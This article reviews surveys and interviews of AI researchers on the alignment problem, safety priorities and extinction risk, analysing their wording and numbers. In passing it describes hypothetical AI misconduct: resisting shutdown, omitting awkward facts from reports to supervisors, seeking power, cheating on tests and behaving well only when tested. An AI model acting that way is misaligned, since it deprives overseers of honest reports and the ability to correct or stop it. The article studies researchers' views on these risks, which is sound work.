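AI Impacts and its readers have drawn different conclusions from these numbers. In its write-up of the 2016 survey, AI Impacts saw "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, citing the two thirds of respondents who thought Russell's problem at least moderately important and the third who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. This is a fair description of support for the premises but a generous one of support for the conclusions, because 63% said that working on the problem was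 less valuable than working on other problems.

The blogger Scott Alexander focused on that mismatch. On his charitable reading, researchers believed that badly chosen goals could cause major trouble but saw little point in working on the problem yet. On his less charitable reading, they may have accepted each step of the argument without becoming worried. He compared this to the way many people agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries because acting on the belief would be a lot of work and would look strange.

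Alexander supported this with a rough calculation. About 50% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to high-level machine intelligence within ten years, about 40% thought it more likely than not that AI progress would become explosive afterwards, and 70% considered Russell's problem at least moderately important. If these beliefs are independent, 14% of researchers hold all three (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7). Only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field, and 1.4% called it much more valuable to work on than other problems in the field.

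Alexander acknowledged that the beliefs might not be independent. A bigger weakness is that a person can hold all three and still choose a lower answer without contradiction. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of such machines within ten years also thinks there is a 90% chance they will take longer, and "moderately important" is far below "among the most important". The calculation is a reason to suspect that some researchers hadn't worked out what their beliefs implied, but it can't show how many.

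Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to the 2023 results. Mowshowitz could understand a researcher who thinks alignment is easy, but not one who expects machines to outperform people at everything and still does not rank this problem among the most important in the field. On that view, far more than 13% should have chosen the top answer. Mowshowitz wondered whether the fall from 21% was noise, whether respondents were rejecting Russell's formulation, or whether they were drifting toward moderate answers in general. The margins above make noise unlikely, and the move toward the middle supports the last explanation.

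A reader replied to Mowshowitz by citing the mathematician Richard Hamming, who held that a problem is important only if researchers have a reasonable way to attack it, however large the consequences of solving it. Time travel isn't an important problem in physics by that standard, because nobody knows where to start. A researcher who applied it could expect very powerful machines and fear what they might do, but still not count alignment among the field's most important problems.

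This is a good defence of the individual researcher, but it probably doesn't describe how most respondents understood the question. If they had called a problem important only when they saw a way to make progress on it, their answers on importance and value should be close together. In 2016, however, 39% called the problem at least very important, while only 8% called it more valuable to work on. Most respondents seem to have rated importance by the stakes, and Mowshowitz has a strong point about those.

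AI Impacts also didn't ask the same question about any other problem, such as reliability or robotics, so we can't tell whether 13% is low compared with other problems in AI. If each respondent would put five out of fifty problems among the most important, the average problem would get 10%, and 13% would be slightly above average.

### How well the question measures views on alignment

Respondents gave one set of answers to an argument that makes two claims: that a system will neglect whatever its objective omits, and that it will resist shutdown and gather resources. A respondent who accepted the first claim but rejected the second had no way to say so. An answer of "moderately important" might therefore mean mild agreement with the whole argument or strong agreement with half of it.

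Published researchers seem to find Russell's point about omitted variables more convincing than the claim about gaining power. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043. Of those who answered, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to Russell's point. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance.

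This matters most for the difficulty answers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Peter Eckersley as saying that the risk of instrumental convergence motivates most concerns about the difficulty of aligning future AI. If that's right, respondents who doubted that machines would seek power had less reason to call the problem hard, and the 57% may understate how hard those respondents would find it if they accepted the whole argument.

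The wording pushes answers in the other direction. Respondents read that human values are "(at best) very difficult to pin down" shortly before they rate how difficult the problem is. The passage is also a well-known expert's case for taking the problem seriously, presented without a counterargument. In 2016 it came near the end of the survey, after a question that gave human extinction as an example of what advanced AI might lead to. AI Impacts tests alternative wordings for many of its forecasting questions, but it used the same passage in all three surveys, so the size of these effects is unknown.

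The word "alignment" never appears in the passage, only the statement that the machine's utility function may not be perfectly "aligned" with human values. The omission probably helped in the early rounds, when many machine-learning researchers associated talk of value alignment with science fiction. But the survey therefore recorded opinions about Russell's argument, which other people then reported as opinions about alignment. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues presented the answers as views on "the alignment problem". In the version published in 2025, they more cautiously called the passage Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI.

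*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes a later book in which Russell describes a failure of value alignment as giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". This matches the first half of the survey passage. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, defines alignment more broadly, as the challenge of getting AI systems to "reliably pursue human values and interests".

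A system can fail that broader test even if its developers choose a perfect objective, because training may give it a different one. Russell assumes in the passage that the machine pursues the objective people give it, so the answers don't cover this part of the problem.

Finally, the survey measures difficulty only against "other problems in AI", and many of the problems respondents might have had in mind in 2016, or even in 2023, have since been solved. In 2016, respondents expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for students, and about 43 years to routinely prove publishable theorems by itself. AI systems now solve Putnam problems at that level and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

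Respondents' answers about whether alignment is harder than other problems can change when the set of other problems changes, even if alignment stays equally difficult. If alignment ranks 7 in difficulty among ten problems, with 10 the hardest, it is harder than six of the other nine, so a respondent would probably call it harder than other problems. If researchers then solve the five easiest, alignment is harder than only one of the four others left, and the same respondent might call it easier. Someone who still counts the solved problems would call alignment harder, since those problems proved manageable and alignment remains unsolved.

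The comparison also leaves out how much time is available. Whether a problem is manageable depends on whether people have two years or forty to solve it, as well as on how hard it is compared with other problems. The 57% who called Russell's problem harder than others did not say how long they thought it would take to solve, or whether they expected a solution before machines became capable enough to make one necessary.

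## What published researchers said about safety priorities, explainable systems and loss of control

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of published researchers said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. Only 31% of those shown Russell's problem called it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. These results are compatible because safety research covers much more than Russell's problem, and respondents made a different comparison in each question.

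### Priority for safety research

AI Impacts defined AI safety research as any AI-related research that aims mainly to minimize the potential risks of AI systems instead of improving their capabilities. Safety gains that come from making systems more capable don't count. Respondents also read four examples:

- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, so that systems are safer and more robust
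- research on long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification of AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification
- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

They then said how much society should prioritize this research compared with how much it does now.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
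| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| Number of answers | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

The share of researchers wanting more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 (69% on AI Impacts' results page, presumably because of rounding). For 2016, Grace and colleagues originally gave 48% in their text and figures adding up to 47% in their table. These discrepancies hardly matter, since a 19-point rise is about twice the 95% margin of error. The further rise to 70% in 2023 is well within that margin.

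Nearly all the growth was in the top answer, "much more". AI Impacts points out that a third of respondents chose it in both 2022 and 2023, over twice the 2016 share.

The trend is hard to interpret because "more than now" refers to a different level of effort in each survey. A researcher who thinks safety should get 2% of all AI research would answer "about the same" if the field spent 100 units and 2 went to safety. If the field later spent 400 units and 4 went to safety, the same researcher, with the same view, would answer "more", because safety's share had fallen to 1% even though spending on it had doubled. The rise since 2016 could therefore mean that researchers came to want more safety research, that safety fell further behind the rest of the field, or both.

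In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues report that 68% of the machine-learning researchers they surveyed in 2019 wanted AI safety prioritized more. They warn that this may differ from the 2016 result because the surveys defined AI safety differently, so it doesn't establish that the whole rise happened before 2020.

In 2023, AI Impacts tested a change of wording by showing half the respondents a fifth example of safety research, on finding and reducing biases in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, whose average answers differed by only about 0.03 points on the five-point scale. So the 70% figure doesn't depend on whether the list mentions bias. The test doesn't show how many respondents had alignment in mind, because both lists also included interpretability and policy research.

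Respondents could also ask for more safety research without saying what society should spend less on, whereas the question about Russell's problem required a comparison with other work in AI. A researcher could want more safety research and still think that most of the field, including their own group, should carry on as before.

### Whether AI will explain its decisions by 2028

In 2023 AI Impacts added a question asking 912 people whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Grace and colleagues specified that the AI must correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, but that the decision itself needn't be correct.

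If a bank's AI rejects a loan because of the applicant's address but gives low income as the reason, its explanation is false, even if it sounds sensible. An explanation that cited the address would be true, even though the decision may be unfair. True explanations would help with alignment because people could see when a system was pursuing something they didn't intend. Without them, people could miss that a system behaves well in tests for reasons that no longer apply once it is in use.

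Most respondents were doubtful. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues report these answers:

| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (over 90%) | 5% |

AI Impacts misprints the first figure as 5% on its results page, where the answers add up to only 80%.

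In total, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. But "unlikely" included chances of up to 40%, so many of these respondents may have considered success quite possible. The average probability is about 36% if each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range.

This question is unusually useful because people will be able to compare its answers with real systems by the end of 2028. Most of the other answers about safety can't turn out right or wrong. People will still have to agree on how to tell whether an explanation is true, which is an unsolved part of the problem.

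### What respondents expected of systems in 2043

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, and got between 649 and 667 answers for each. Of those who answered, 82% expected some systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals, 81% thought it likely or very likely that some would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69% expected some to frequently behave in ways that surprise humans.

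The median respondent gave an even chance that at least some systems in 2043 could be "trusted to accurately explain their actions", compared with "unlikely" for the 2028 question. The difference may not reflect only 15 years of expected progress, because the 2043 condition is also easier to meet. One trustworthy model would be enough, while the 2028 question is about typical systems.

Of the eleven traits, only power-seeking had a median below 50%. Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister of them, because it is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause an extinction-level outcome. The result is mildly reassuring about what respondents expected, especially since a single power-seeking system would have counted. But it is consistent with their answers about extinction. Someone who gives a 30% chance that some systems will seek power, and a 20% chance that this would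 end in disaster, arrives at 6%, close to the median answer on extinction.

These answers are weak evidence of whether respondents expected alignment to succeed. A system could find unexpected ways to achieve its goals by proving a theorem with a strange method, which would please its developers, or by cheating on a test, which would alarm them. Respondents also disagreed a lot, and no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

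### How concerning wrongly set goals are

In another 2023 question, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. They ranked the scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern", and the two closest to alignment ranked fairly low. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals are "not set right" came seventh. The scenario in which systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the role of humans in decisions came tenth.

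The paper's text gives no percentages for these two scenarios, but reports that for each of the eleven scenarios, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

Respondents who rated deepfakes as more concerning than wrongly set goals did not necessarily consider them more dangerous. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't distinguish between these reasons. False information was already spreading in 2023, so respondents didn't have to wonder whether it would happen. The question also covered the thirty years to 2053, only a few years after the 2047 forecast for high-level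 machine intelligence. Someone who expected wrongly set goals to become dangerous only with such machines might therefore have rated them low.

### The three extinction questions

Of AI Impacts' three versions of the extinction question, the broad one covers future AI advances in general, and a second covers only "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, adds the 100-year limit to the broad version. Grace and colleagues report these results:

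| Version | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the broad version of the question, 51% on the control version and 41% on the version with a time limit. One passage in the paper describes these as the shares giving "greater than" 10%. That can't be right for the control version, because the median answer was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered above 10%.

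The control version should have produced the lower numbers, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause an extinction-level outcome. Others include people deliberately using AI to build weapons. For any consistent person:

P(AI causes it) = P(through loss of control) + P(in some other way)

The last term can't be negative, so the total can't be smaller than the part due to loss of control. Yet in both years the median for loss of control was twice the median for the total.

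Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. In 2022 AI Impacts gave random differences between the groups as one possible explanation and the *representativeness heuristic* as another. This heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. For example, a dam failure caused by an earthquake can seem more likely than a dam failure from any cause, because the earthquake makes the failure easy to imagine. "Human inability to control" AI could have the same effect, since it names a specific cause that the broad version leaves out.

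With the 2022 data alone, chance was a reasonable explanation for the difference between the means, which was 4.8 points with a 95% margin of error of 5.4 points. Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 difference of 3.2 points, because the larger groups reduced the margin of error to 2.3 points.

The effect is much smaller than the doubled median suggests. The shares of respondents who answered at least 10% were 47% and 51%. Because these are just below and just above half, a four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

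Some respondents may also have misread the control version. A hurried reader could assume that humanity cannot control AI and estimate how likely extinction would then be. If this reader thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control, and a 40% chance of extinction if that happens, the correct answer is 8%, but this reader would answer 40%. A few such answers would noticeably raise the mean.

There is a larger inconsistency between the three extinction versions and the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. Almost every respondent answered that question and one of the extinction versions. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcomes a mean of 9%, but the mean across the three extinction versions was about 17%. The 9% should be the higher figure, because it also covers other terrible outcomes and respondents were told to assume that the machines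 will exist. The format probably caused the difference. In the long-run question, people divided 100% among five outcomes, so a high number for one left less for the others. The median was 5% on that question and on two of the three extinction versions, so the typical answer varied much less than the mean.

### Researchers' views of other people's fears

Many of the same researchers thought that people's concerns about AI came largely from misunderstandings. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% said almost entirely and 44% said to a large extent, a total of 55%, compared with 59% in 2022. Another 29% said somewhat, and 17% said not much or hardly at all.

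The 55% who think other people's concerns are largely misunderstandings seem at odds with the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The two groups may be mostly different people, but they must overlap. Their shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of researchers hold both views, give or take sampling error. By the same arithmetic, at least 25% think other people's concerns are largely misunderstandings and also want more priority for safety research.

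A researcher can consistently hold both views if the misunderstanding is about the reasons for worrying. The researcher might hear a relative say that chatbots are conscious and resent their users, and put this down to a misunderstanding, but still give a 5% chance of disaster because people could set a powerful system's goals badly. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public, which fits this explanation.

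It is unclear from the question's wording, though, who "people" are or which risks concern them. If respondents meant safety specialists, who give much higher estimates of the risk, it would be harder to explain why so many researchers attribute the specialists' concern to misunderstanding while sharing a milder form of it. AI Impacts could have avoided the problem by asking separately about the public and about other researchers.

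### Whether safety is keeping pace

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys had no question on whether alignment is keeping pace with AI capabilities. The question about how much to prioritize safety research comes close, but people can want more of this research even if it's going well, or want less because they think it's hopeless.

In 2023, 675 people answered a question about what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint that 35% preferred slower progress, including 5% who wanted it "much slower", while 27% preferred the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress. Researchers who thought safety was falling dangerously behind would have had a reason to choose a slower pace, so this is weak evidence that most didn't think so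 in 2023. But some may have worried about safety and still wanted faster progress for the sake of medicine, or because they expected more capable systems to help with safety research.

Published researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and about the same chance that at least some systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions. These forecasts are the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two timelines. Based on them, researchers don't seem to have been confident that trustworthy explanations would come first, but the forecasts don't show which order they expected. A researcher who expected both developments to arrive together could give the same answers as one who expected only one of them to happen by the 2040s.

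## Other surveys and interviews of machine-learning researchers

Other teams have surveyed much the same people as AI Impacts but with different questions, and their main results vary widely. In one survey, the median researcher gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In another, 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. In a third, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Most of this variation probably comes from differences in the questions, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Two smaller projects studied how much researchers know about alignment, which the big surveys mostly leave out.

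### A lower median from the same conferences

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used for its 2016 and 2022 surveys. They contacted 2,652 authors in autumn 2019, and 524 (20%) responded. They also recontacted the 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and 84 replied.

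Respondents gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of human-level or high-level machine intelligence on humanity. These are the medians for the 373 people who answered:

| Long-run effect | Median probability |
| --- | --- |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 2% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| More or less neutral | 16% |
| On balance good | 27% |
| Extremely good | 20% |

The medians add up to only 75% because each row has its own middle respondent.

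AI Impacts got a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2022. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues asked most people about less capable machines, which can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The AI Impacts definition covers every task. But Zhang and colleagues kept that definition for the people they recontacted, and found no significant difference in overall outlook between the two groups. The recontacted group was small, so this doesn't settle whether the definition made a difference.

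It seems more likely that the median just moved from one round number to another. Zhang and colleagues turned the answers into a score on which 1 means "on balance good" and 0 means "more or less neutral". The average score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that could be chance. A slight shift in the answers would be enough to move the median this much, as with its jump between 2023 and 2024.

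The score is a poor measure of how much researchers fear disaster. If "extremely good" counts as 2 and "extremely bad" as −2, a researcher who thinks flourishing and extinction are equally likely scores 0, the same as one who expects nothing much to happen.

People who replied were more likely to work in universities than people who didn't, and had lower h-indexes, which measure how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in 2023, so both samples probably include too few senior people and company staff.

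Although these researchers assigned a low probability to disaster, 68% of them wanted society to prioritize AI safety more.

### Language researchers and their guesses about each other

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They targeted people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 people who qualified, of whom 327 (about 5%) took part.

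Most of the 6,323 never got a personal invitation, so this 5% isn't quite a response rate. The team advertised on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, and promised a $10 charity donation for each respondent. About 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Americans were overrepresented, making up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association.

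Respondents marked each statement "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option, but they could say that a question was badly posed or that they didn't know enough. One statement was that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. The share was higher among women (46%) and among people who identified as part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%).

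Many respondents disliked this statement. Some said that the comparison to nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues therefore think 36% understates how many are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the training data, the design and how the systems are used.

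The word "plausible" is a bigger problem, because one person might call a 1% chance plausible and another might require 30%. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey that same summer gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and set no deadline, while the NLP researchers had to consider only this century and only disasters caused by AI decisions. These differences may help explain why the NLP figure was only 36%, even though a disaster on the scale of nuclear war is a lower threshold than extinction.

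Someone could also agree with the statement without being concerned about alignment. They might be thinking of an early-warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, which is a failure of accuracy that can happen even when the system's goal is well chosen.

The survey was also a *metasurvey*, meaning that respondents gave their own view of each statement and guessed what share of the target group would agree with it. They chose their guesses from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

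Respondents correctly guessed that their colleagues were split on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their estimates were close to the actual results. The survey left each respondent to define AGI. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward it.

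A correct guess on a question that divides the field about evenly is weak evidence that respondents know what their colleagues think, because a person with no idea will tend to choose the middle range anyway. Questions with lopsided answers are a better test, and respondents did badly on them. They guessed that 47% of colleagues believed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Similarly, 67% thought that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, at about 21 percentage points.

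Mistakes like these can affect what people work on. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic they think is important because they expect reviewers to dismiss it. Alignment could easily have been such a topic in 2022, but the survey included no statement about alignment itself.

### One worry each

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) chose to ask the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than ask for probabilities. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

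The University College London team ran the survey from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and first published results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and offered no payment. This group is broader than the one that AI Impacts surveys, since it includes social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences.

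The response rate depends on what counts as a response. Of those emailed, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team analyzed 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts contrasts the 4% with its own 15% from 2023, but AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question. The 7.6% is a closer comparison, and the AI Impacts rate is still about twice as high. AI Impacts also notes that the London team doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias.

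The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. The table shows the four most common categories, followed by those most closely related to alignment.

| Category | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
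| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% figure that the team highlights covers only the existential risk category. Alignment and control is a separate category, although many people who fear extinction from AI fear it because they expect alignment to fail. Merging the two would give between 4.0% and 7.4%, depending on how many answers fell into both. At 7.4%, the merged category would rank fourth, just above jobs. The low ranking therefore depends partly on how the team grouped the answers, but even adding the last three rows to the merged category would raise the maximum to only 12%.

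Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because people can take extinction seriously and still name something else as their greatest worry.

Of all respondents, 51% thought AGI inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% put existential risk or alignment first, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater.

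O'Donovan and colleagues describe three other recent surveys. One covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% of whom prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Respondents had little reason to disagree, since each could decide what counted as acceptable. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts, who, like the public, wanted more regulation. These results concern AI's risks in general, so they can't show whether researchers have changed their minds about alignment since 2023.

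### What researchers said when someone explained the argument

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about advanced AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations.

Gates presented the alignment argument through the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Engineers find it hard to translate such goals into mathematics that a system can optimize, and may still find it hard when systems are far more capable. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will not optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

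A second claim was that the AI chief executive would notice that some of its plans fail because people shut it down, which would give it a reason to prevent shutdown. If its supervisors approved plans based on a one-page memo, it could leave out the awkward facts.

Gates therefore got separate reactions to the two claims that Russell's passage combines. Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first claim, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point in the conversation. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 (60%) did. These similar percentages don't fit well with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which respondents found power-seeking much less likely than unexpected ways of achieving goals. But resisting shutdown is narrower than seeking power, and calling an argument valid is different from predicting that something will happen by 2043.

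Many views were unsettled. Of those who responded to the first claim, 58 called it invalid at some point, but only 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 people gave both answers in a single conversation. A questionnaire that allowed only one answer would not have recorded this.

Researchers who rejected the first claim often said that alignment problems would be solved in the normal course of AI development. Others said that companies would test systems and catch problems before release, that designers would choose objectives that avoid the danger, or that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and that society copes with badly motivated people. The most common replies to the second claim were that developers wouldn't create such incentives and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Separately, 17 interviewees said they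 worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 said that other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

Researchers who reply that normal development will solve the alignment problem accept that the problem exists. They could tell AI Impacts that alignment is important, and even hard, but no more valuable to work on than anything else. This may explain some of the answers that puzzled readers of those surveys. Their view is also a prediction about incentives, and it is most convincing for failures that annoy customers. A developer will fix a chatbot that ignores instructions because it loses sales, but a system that behaves well until it has a chance to avoid shutdown creates no such incentive before then.

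The comparison with badly motivated people has a similar limit. Society copes with them partly because no single person is much more capable than everyone else, but an advanced AI might be.

Gates also asked some researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded response, 13 were potentially interested and three already worked on the long-term safety of AI. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so the share who were interested was probably lower among all 97. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often said the problem wasn't theirs to address, because their skills and priorities lay elsewhere.

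About five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. The interview had a lasting effect on the beliefs of 42 of them (51%), and 12 (15%) had done something new in their work as a result. None of those 12 had said in the interview that they might be interested in alignment research. This could be chance with so few people, but it is a reason not to put much weight on stated interest.

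The counts are rough. One person did most of the labeling of the transcripts, and nobody checked all the labels. Anyone who called an argument valid even once counts as accepting it, which tilts the counts toward acceptance. Gates also spoke with the researchers directly, and some may have agreed out of politeness.

### How well researchers know the field's ideas

76% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Severin Field reviewed 42 of Gates's interviews to find the most common objections, then examined the gap in familiarity more closely for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

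Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded (about 10%). Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field did the study. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that program.

Very few of the respondents were safety researchers. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. Those percentages match a total of 86 people, not 111, which would mean eight safety researchers. But the average answers Field gives for the safety researchers match only a group of seven.

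Respondents rated how well they knew the alignment problem and three other terms from alignment research, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". *Scalable oversight* means ways of supervising and evaluating AI systems that are becoming more capable than their supervisors. For example, a person who can't check a million lines of code might have a second AI system pick out the hundred most suspicious and check only those. *Instrumental convergence* is the pattern in Russell's passage, in which almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to reflect.

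| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure covers respondents who knew the concept well or a fair amount, and about 16% more knew a little about it.

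Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard of it. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which most machine-learning researchers do routinely. Likewise, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most respondents didn't know the term for that idea. The ratings could also overstate what people know, since nobody tested whether those who claimed to know a term could explain it.

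Field's respondents also rated their agreement with statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
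| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups hardly differ on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they differ a lot on whether people could switch it off anyway and on whether today's methods lead to AGI. This is only suggestive because the comparison includes just seven or eight safety researchers, but it matches what Gates heard in the interviews, where many objections were about people's ability to catch and correct a bad system.

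### Knowledge and concern

In Field's data, people who knew AI safety terms worried more. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view.

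The seven safety researchers may explain much of this. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight, and 15% of 26 is four people. None of those four was a safety researcher, because the safety researchers' seven answers averaged 1.29, and the total of 9 is too low to include an "agree". If all seven knew the term, then four of the other 19 respondents agreed, or 21%. Excluding the safety researchers would then reduce the gap from 41% from 26 points to 20, which is within the margin of error of about 21 points for groups this small. The 12-point difference on instrumental convergence is within the margin even with the safety researchers included.

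*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* concludes that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. On this reading, people who learn why a capable system might resist shutdown become more concerned because they stop assuming that an off switch will be enough.

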